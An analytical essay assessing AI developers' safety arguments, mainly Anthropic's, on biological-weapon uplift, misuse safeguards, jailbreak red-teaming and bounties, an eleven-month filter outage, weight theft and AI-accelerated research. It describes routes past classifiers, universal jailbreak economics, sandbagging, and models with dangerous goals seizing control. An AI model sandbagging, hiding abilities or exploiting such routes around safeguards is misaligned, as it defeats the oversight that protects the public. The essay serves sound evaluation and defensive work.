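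Once models know enough biology, the argument that they don't add to the risk depends on hands-on skill being a barrier. Much laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. If this is the main barrier, a chatbot that writes excellent instructions may still add little to the risk. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally agree that tacit knowledge is important, but some think its role as a barrier may be overstated. The planning trial can't resolve this disagreement because its participants did no laboratory work.

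*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Novices attempted complex biological tasks in a real laboratory, some with access to AI models and some without. The models did not raise the share of people who finished the tasks in the time allowed. In exploratory analyses, however, people with AI help found it easier to start and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like.

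The trial's result supports a non-contribution argument about novices and the models of mid-2025, and it is a good reason not to treat high scores on written questions as proof that a model is dangerous. It gives less support to an argument about today's models or about patient attackers. A person who gets further through a procedure before the study ends may finish it given several more months. The trial also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's result for Opus 4, because a model can greatly improve a person's written plan without improving their skill at carrying it out.

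Another 2026 trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested only work done at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. This design covers more kinds of knowledge than a single planning exercise, but it leaves out physical work, so a developer would also need a laboratory trial.

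Models can also underperform in tests. Mythos 5.1 refused testers so often that Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version, and even that version occasionally refused or did poorly on harmful biology tasks. Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions. A model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff used Mythos 5.1 found no cases of this, though monitoring is least likely to catch a model that is good at hiding its abilities.

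A test can also understate a model's ability because testers give the model too little to work with. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, looked at a task in which models and people design RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), which would cost about $50. The review estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources the model had. Models often do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer, so the score may understate what a well-funded team could get from the model.

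### What Anthropic argues about its newest models

For known weapons, Anthropic no longer argues that its strongest models do not add to the risk. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold, so it treats the model as if it did and relies on safeguards. It says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. This approach is cautious about release, but it gives the public less information about uplift. For example, the February Risk Report gave the planning trial results for Opus 4 because Anthropic had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6, its best model at the time.

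That February, Anthropic reserved uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result could determine whether a model needed the stricter protections. By September, it said it might skip even these trials when the result was unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but acknowledged uncertainty.

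For the strongest models, developers now make the non-contribution argument about novel weapons, where the test is whether a model can replace a leading specialist. Mythos 5.1's testers therefore included specialists, and they rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert). The biologists gave a median of 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given a model a 4. The testers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, gave reassuring answers about practical obstacles until users challenged it, and made errors that only an expert would notice.

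Another exercise in the same system card is less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. In two teams the biologist specialised in plant disease, and in the other three the biologist was a general microbiologist. The specialist teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

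This is evidence against a general claim that the model cannot make up for missing expertise, but it does not show that the model can replace one of the few leading specialists in weapons development. The task was defensive, there were only five teams, and all of them had the model, so nobody could measure what it added. The outside review agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold, but objected that the finding rests on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent check of the biological and chemical evidence, although outsiders had tested the model for other risks.

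The bigger difficulty is that the threshold, as revised in May, leaves a gap between helping experts and replacing them. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its Risk Report two months later, the company repeated that its models might significantly help such attackers without meeting the threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

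A model that significantly helps an attacker adds to the risk. Anthropic can truthfully say that Mythos 5 is below its threshold, but it cannot make a non-contribution argument in the ordinary sense. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that a model replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. He also expects companies to take precautions when a model is plainly risky but technically below a threshold. Anthropic did this by restricting access to some advanced biology in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Its claim of low risk from novel weapons therefore depends partly on safeguards, and a reviewer should test them as part of the argument.

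### What observed misuse adds

Developers can also look at how attackers use their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology. The investigators judged uplift by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

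The evidence is clearest for hacking. Several criminals, a state spy and a politically motivated individual who used stolen access keys each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic estimates that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software, and rebuild the software until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals took login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The investigators had no control group, so they could not measure the uplift as a trial would. But these cases make it hard to argue that Anthropic's models add nothing to the risk of serious cybercrime, which is not among the four catastrophic threats in Anthropic's table.

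There is less evidence of misuse in biology. WDBO (2026), an American broadcaster, reported that the cases included attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Earlier examples of biological misuse had mostly come from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, told the newspaper that the findings showed state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. If he is right, a developer that tests only whether a model helps novices would overlook the attackers in at least some of these cases.

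A single confirmed case in which a model gave an attacker an ability they lacked can refute a non-contribution argument, but a period without successful attacks is only weak evidence for one. In the earlier worked example, attackers succeeded 0.1 times a year without AI and 0.5 times a year with a strong, unprotected model. If successes occur at random, the chance of seeing none in eight months is about 94% at the first rate and 72% at the second. Eight months without a successful attack would therefore barely help distinguish a harmless model from one that had made successful attacks five times as frequent.

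Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in these operations, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Those models have stronger safeguards, so the finding cannot show that the models would be harmless without them. Anthropic can also miss misuse. The Next Web reported that on the platforms where contractors rated answers from Anthropic's models, a setting switched off both the biological filters and the logging of flagged messages for eleven months. Nobody was in a position to notice misuse there until Anthropic later searched the transcripts, and it found none that was clearly concerning.

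## How can a developer show that its safeguards against misuse are enough?

A mitigation argument has to show that getting past the safeguards takes more effort than nearly all attackers will put in, and that attackers cannot avoid the safeguards by another route. It does not have to show that the safeguards stop everyone, because someone with enough time and skill can usually find a way past a filter.

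*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls an argument that safeguards are enough a "control" safety case, and an argument that a model cannot do something dangerous an "inability" case. Anthropic has published a real control case for biological weapons, argued mostly in words. Researchers from AISI and elsewhere have shown how a hypothetical developer could make the same argument with numbers, and their version shows which facts Anthropic has to supply.

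### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that could help a novice carry out a large-scale attack. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and must spend more than two weeks on the attack for it to count as an attempt. The developer has trained the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the chatbot and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

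Experts write harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get answers from the protected model. The developer records how many requests each tester has got the model to fulfill after a given amount of work. It scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's, so a jailbreak that ruins the model's answers gets a low score.

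Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer measures the delay from bans separately. Another group measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester would have been banned. The result is a curve, E(r), of the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

The curve is useful only if the testers are at least as good as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, and make sure they own no shares in the company. The testers could buy jailbreaks on the black market, as an attacker might. They could also start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often could not do.

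The developer then calculates the risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the model's uplift. (The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the world without the model contains the chance of success with an unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

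Safeguards affect this calculation by slowing the attacker down. If he would send Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take him r/Q days. With the protected model they take r/Q + E(r) days, and leave him exactly as far along:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The risk falls because some attackers give up before they have got as much help as they need.

### A worked example

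Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 novices a year attempt an attack. Eighty give up after three months, 15 after six months and five after a year. The red team finds that for each day of work with the unprotected model, a novice using the protected one would need two extra days to get past the safeguards. The work takes three times as long, so a novice would get as far in a year with the protected model as in four months with the unprotected one.

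| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 6 months | 15 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5 | 0.8% | 6% | 0.9% |
| **Expected successes a year** | **100** | **0.063** | **1.000** | **0.091** |

The unprotected model adds 0.937 successes a year. The protected model adds 0.028, which is within the limit of 0.05 from the earlier worked example.

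Now suppose that attackers find a better technique, and each day of work requires one extra day instead of two. A three-month attempt then achieves as much as six weeks with the unprotected model, and a year achieves as much as six months. If the chance of success after six weeks with the unprotected model is 0.08%, the protected model adds 0.176 successes a year, about six times as many as before. The risk increases by much more than the attackers' speed because the chance of success grows steeply with the length of the project.

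The five attackers patient enough to keep going for a year make 5% of the attempts but account for about half of the successes with the protected model. A developer who misjudges how many such attackers exist could get the risk estimate badly wrong, even with a perfect red team.

The example also shows why developers worry about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any request in a field. If an attacker takes a month to find one and it then works every time, he is as productive for the remaining eleven months as he would be with the unprotected model.

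If the safeguards are strong enough, the formula estimates that attackers are less likely to succeed with the model than without it. Real attackers would stop using the model in that case, so the developer should count its uplift as zero instead of subtracting from the risk.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and admit that some of them are false. For example, the model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that novices send a protected model the same requests in the same order, and that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. They argue that the developer can allow for each of these by choosing cautious figures. But if the figures are too cautious, the calculation will keep raising false alarms, and the developer may start ignoring the results.

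### How quickly the developer has to react

Safeguards can get weaker after release, when many more people start looking for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is approaching the limit, the developer would have one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers still need time to finish their projects, so the risk doesn't rise immediately. In the example, it crosses the limit after three months. A developer that needs one month for repairs therefore has about two months to notice the problem.

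This margin exists only for slow attacks. If someone could cause the harm within days of getting help, the developer would have no time to react. Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved. They also assume that the jailbreak does not attract new attackers, which seems optimistic if it becomes widely known.

### Anthropic's core assumption

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic made its case without an uplift model. It assumed that building a biological weapon takes months, and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On these assumptions, the jailbreaks that matter most are universal ones that don't make the model's answers worse. A jailbreak that works for only one afternoon, or makes the model unreliable, would not give a non-expert enough help to finish such a long project.

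Anthropic acknowledged that it could be wrong, and that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. The company thought this less likely and said its classifiers are also meant to block short requests, but it was less confident in its safeguards against this kind of attack.

Mowshowitz reasonably objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, so a single conversation could make a large difference. In an attack with ten steps, raising the chance of success at one step from 1% to 50% makes the whole attack fifty times as likely to succeed. Anthropic's assumption is more likely to hold if the attacker lacks laboratory skill, which a chatbot cannot teach in an afternoon, than if the attacker lacks a fact.

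The assumption also concerns novices, but the people Anthropic has caught so far were working scientists. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five biological cases from the company's September 2026 report on misuse, in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning, although it could not tell whether anyone intended harm. Scientists may need much less help than novices, and their questions look more like ordinary research.

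### The routes past the safeguards

Anthropic listed eight ways an attacker might get sustained help, but withheld one from the public version. The table lists the other seven.

| Route | Why Anthropic thought the risk was low |
|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are rare, and Anthropic repairs the ones it finds |
| Discover a universal jailbreak alone | Even large groups of testers find few, and most of these seem to make the answers much worse |
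| Get one from someone else, such as a black-market seller | The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it, and the buyer would risk detection |
| Abuse a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets these customers and watches for leaked access keys |
| Steal the weights | Most attackers would find this very hard |
| Use a version that someone else made from stolen weights | The thief would have to spread it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down |
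| Ask harmless-looking questions that add up to a weapon | Anthropic designed the classifiers to limit this tactic |

The exemptions exist because the filters also block legitimate work. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic also offered unfiltered models on isolated government networks to people with US security clearances.

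Anthropic's main evidence on jailbreaks came from a bounty programme. Approved testers tried to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and could earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 people took part each month. Anthropic also hired firms to search public and hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Between May 2025 and February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers.

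The bounty is larger than the whole budget of the novice modelled by Clymer and colleagues, so most people with one jailbreak to sell would earn more by selling it to Anthropic. But a seller with ten buyers at $5,000 each would earn more than the bounty. Anthropic accepts that a jailbreak worth more elsewhere would undermine the programme, and it searches black markets partly for that reason. The firms it hired to search found nothing, but Anthropic concedes that this may be because they never got into the places where people trade jailbreaks.

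In May 2025, Anthropic said it planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks with more powerful classifiers, as another source of evidence. These can be more accurate than live filters because no user is waiting for an answer. By the following February, the company had given this work a lower priority because the results had not been actionable enough. That left it more dependent on outsiders to report jailbreaks, though the decision may have been sensible.

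### How often can attackers get through?

In the same analysis from 2025, Anthropic had forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is equivalent to between 37 and 73 days a year. The share of time depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts:

exposure = jailbreaks a year × days until repair ÷ 365

If three appear each year and Anthropic takes three weeks to repair each one, attackers can use one on 63 days a year, or about one day in six. If repairs take six weeks, they can use one about one day in three, and the forecast no longer holds.

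By February, Anthropic knew of no public jailbreaks in more than six months, which was better than the forecast. But Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks its testers found privately, and it was still working on the latest. The delay did less harm while those jailbreaks stayed secret. If one had become public, the forecast would have depended on a repair process that was already too slow. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, can retrain its safeguards overnight.

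By Anthropic's reasoning, an attacker would gain much less from sixty days of exposure scattered over a year than from sixty days in a row, which could cover a large part of the project. A forecast of the longest single gap would therefore be more useful to a reviewer than the average share of days exposed.

Safeguards are costly, so the developer will be tempted to trim them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). Safeguards also hinder honest researchers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because developing a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company later rewrote the filter's rules to let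 more harmless work through.

When a developer narrows a filter, the old test results no longer fully apply. As of February, Anthropic's practice was to run a special bounty before making any major change to its classifiers. It concluded then that the risk from known biological and chemical weapons was "very low but not negligible", and that its safeguards met the standard it recommends to the industry.

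### Eleven months without filters

The argument had a flaw that no tester had found. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate answers from Anthropic's models. The Next Web reported this in August, when the company disclosed the problem. About 50,000 people had access, roughly five times the number allowed under the largest exemption, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

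The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Outside vendors had hired and checked the contractors, and many could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

None of the seven published routes describes this. The closest is the abuse of an exemption, but Anthropic itself vets the customers it exempts. The contractors needed neither a jailbreak nor stolen weights, so the clean record on public jailbreaks was irrelevant. The failure broke a more basic assumption, that the safeguards are running wherever people can use the model.

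Clymer and colleagues state this premise as a separate claim, that safeguards will stay in place as long as the model is available. They support it with the developer's policies and the fact that no outsider could remove the safeguards. Neither would have helped here, because the company switched off its own filters by mistake.

Anthropic had considered a related problem in February, when it wrote that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, this would be worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation. It expected such events to be rare. By then, the contractors had been working without the filters for about nine months. Anthropic was already sending the same test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the classifiers blocked the same things. This test would have revealed the gap only if someone had also sent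 the prompts through the contractors' platforms, which the company had not thought of as a source of risk.

The setting also switched off the record of flagged messages. But some contractors and staff were red-teaming these platforms by deliberately asking for dangerous material, and a working filter would have flagged many of their messages. The complete absence of flags should have made someone suspicious, and an automatic alarm for this would take little effort to set up.

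After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming by others. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

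This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to build a weapon, but reading flagged transcripts cannot show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic also argued that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That argument assumes attackers need sustained help, but many short conversations can together provide that help. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, far more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need.

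In a separate failure that came to light in April 2026, a few contractors obtained an access key through a flaw and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the flaw had been open for several weeks.

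In August, Anthropic corrected its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. Its rating for chemical and biological weapons is now "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The company had no evidence that anyone had misused the gap, but it changed the rating because the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. Mowshowitz considers the new rating reasonable for now. He says that if he heard someone had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover.

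Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, and the lower confidence is justified. A red team can estimate how hard a filter is to get through, but it only attacks the routes the developer gives it. Clymer and colleagues' simulation allowed three months between the collapse of the safeguards and an unacceptable risk, and Anthropic's gap lasted almost four times as long. A convincing argument therefore needs a list of every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and regular tests of each.

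### Comparing companies' safeguards

Most developers publish much less than Anthropic does, so outside tests are often the only way to compare them. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried the same jailbreaks on four leading models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They drew mainly on techniques that were already public, testing 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

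| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Timm and colleagues also argue that the weaker companies have no technical excuse, since others already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. They recommend several independent layers, such as separate checks on the user's message, the model's reasoning and its answer, so that an attack that gets past one layer can still be stopped by the next.

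The totals can mislead a reader who cares about one threat. None of the 385 expert combinations that were universal against Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. Ten combinations were universal in biology against its predecessor, Grok 4.3, so xAI seems to have fixed the weakness in biology while leaving the other fields at least as exposed as before. The low cost of breaking Grok 4.5 is therefore strong evidence against a safety argument about explosives or hacking, but not against one about pathogens.

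The zeros for Claude and GPT also don't rule out working jailbreaks. If a tester tries 1,000 random combinations and none works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at the 95% confidence level. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so there could be 300,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. They call their test a minimum standard and say that a model can pass it without being secure.

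Anthropic's experience supports this caution. Its bounty hunters found jailbreaks against its classifiers, and government testers found more. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that Anthropic gave American and British government teams direct access to the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Mowshowitz noticed in the August Risk Report that AISI, the British team, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what is possible. The number of known jailbreaks depends heavily on who is looking, so a developer should say how skilled its testers were and how much access they had.

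FAR.AI's results can expose flaws in an argument that safeguards are enough, but they can't establish that conclusion on their own. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is roughly the starting point of Clymer and colleagues' effort curve. The developer still has to establish how good the jailbroken answers are, how long the jailbreak keeps working, and how many attackers would make the effort to find one.

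### Stolen weights

All these tests cover only attackers who use the model through the developer's service. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, so the argument also needs the premise that attackers will not get the weights.

The blogger Zach Stein-Perlman examined this premise in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which he wrote after four companies had announced in 2025 that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. He thought that those models needed security at level 3 of RAND's five-level scale, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. None of the four companies convinced him that it had reached that level:

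- Anthropic said it was protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups. If true, he considered this adequate, but he found the claim dubious.
- OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risk, without naming the attackers it could withstand. He guessed that its security was slightly above level 2.
- Google DeepMind said it had reached level 2. He believed this, but thought that level 2 was too low.
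- xAI said that a motivated attacker without state backing could not steal its critical information. He found this very implausible, and the company offered no justification.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about Anthropic was that its standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic introduced this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard. He argued that the exclusion probably covers many employees, and that an outsider who hacks one of their accounts gains the same access. The objection is serious because taking over an employee's account is a common way to break into a company. To answer it, Anthropic would have to show that one compromised account is not enough to copy the weights.

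By February 2026, Anthropic was excluding only "sophisticated" insiders and attackers with state backing, though the main text did not define "sophisticated". Excluding states makes sense when the threat is a lone novice, since a government is unlikely to steal a model and give it to him. But as Stein-Perlman points out, weights stolen by a capable group can still spread, because the group might sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. Anthropic considers this unlikely and says it would act to shut down a public copy. Doing so may stop a website from distributing the weights, but it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

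A small chance of theft can push the risk over the limit even when the filters would otherwise keep it under. In the worked example, the protected model adds 0.028 successful attacks a year and the unprotected model adds 0.937. If there is a 5% chance that thieves publish the weights at the start of the year, the expected number of extra successes is 0.95 × 0.028 + 0.05 × 0.937, or about 0.073. This is above the limit of 0.05, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the possible theft. The developer can fix a jailbreak within weeks, but if the weights get out, the higher risk lasts as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

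## Can a developer show that its models are not dangerously speeding up AI research?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were not capable enough to speed up AI research dangerously. It made a narrower version of the argument in August and dropped it in November. Unlike the arguments about misuse, this one involves no attacker. A model that helps its developer with research may harm nobody directly. The danger comes from what the research produces and how little time people have to prepare for it.

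In its February Risk Report, Anthropic was most concerned about lasting changes in the global balance of power. People who control models that can automate research might upset that balance within or between countries. Models with dangerous goals might use new technology to take control themselves. If models automate AI research in particular, progress could become so fast that many other risks arrive at once. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a probability, but the company's best guess was that this threat was the most likely of those it considered to transform the world.

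### How fast is too fast?

Anthropic's February threshold was two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in a single year. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It described the change as minor, but the threshold could be met under one reading and not the other.

Suppose that progress depends equally on researchers' work and on the computing power available for experiments, so that doubling both doubles the pace. If AI doubles what researchers get done and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace. A company could therefore cross a threshold for researcher productivity long before it crossed one for the pace of progress.

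The choice of baseline matters too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. It found that the best score on this index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. One year at the new pace brought almost as much progress as two at the old one, so a threshold based only on pace could have raised a false alarm even if AI had done none of the research. Anthropic's current wording avoids this problem by also requiring that automation is plausibly responsible for a large part of the doubling.

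### The argument in February

Anthropic based its case on what Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not do. Its report listed five pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software engineering problems | Solved about 21 on average |
| Research tasks, first set: improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
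| Research tasks, second set: scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects | Scored 0.613, against a rule-out level of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it could replace an entry-level researcher |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

The research tasks gave Anthropic little support. On the first set, the model had almost no room left to improve its score, so the tasks could no longer distinguish it from a much stronger model. On the second set, it scored 0.013 above the rule-out level, so the test could not show that it fell short of an entry-level researcher. The tests' designer chose that level by judgement, so the 0.013 difference means little in itself.

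Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey. It asked staff whether the model, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They said it could not manage an ambiguous task by itself for a week and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They also thought it lacked taste and was poor at revising its plans when it learned something new.

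These answers are informative about what the model was like to work with. But the respondents could still disagree a lot, because someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at zero would both have answered no.

The staff also estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. If the threshold had concerned researchers' productivity, as some readers thought until April, Anthropic's survey would have been evidence that the model had reached it.

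Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, both in marginal terms and if every developer had similar models and practices.

The weakest step in the argument was from the evidence to the threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic had distinguished the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. The February survey and the second set of research tasks addressed only the first ability, but version 3 of the policy covered models that could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams or "otherwise dramatically accelerate" it. Showing that a model cannot replace a junior researcher does not rule out dramatic acceleration, because the model can still make many researchers much faster.

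### METR's first review

METR reviewed the argument in May 2026 and agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. One reason was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and there were problems with the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a negative one, which matters in a survey of only 16 people.

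METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field. This is good evidence, but much of it was unavailable when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. A developer that needs such evidence has to release its model, and so take the risk, before it can complete its argument.

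METR recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers, and asked Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a revised version of Anthropic's text, notes that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the monitoring of Anthropic's pace and the research tasks behind the public score of 0.613.

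### Faster, but not twice as fast

By August, Anthropic could no longer argue that its models made little difference. The models wrote a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

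Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from very low to low. The August report also covered Model 2, an internal system that appeared stronger than the company's best public models and that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model private does little to reduce this risk, because the model speeds up the developer's own researchers.

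In February, Anthropic argued that the model could not do the work. In August, it argued instead that the model was helping, but by less than the threshold allowed. Rough evidence can be enough to show that a model is nowhere near replacing a researcher, but to show that a speed-up is below 2x when it might be 1.8x or 2.2x, the developer has to measure it accurately.

### What METR measured

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

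The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, the scores alone cannot establish whether the pace doubled.

METR could include models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 published an estimate of 1.7 that did not include the newest of them. An outsider with access only to the public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

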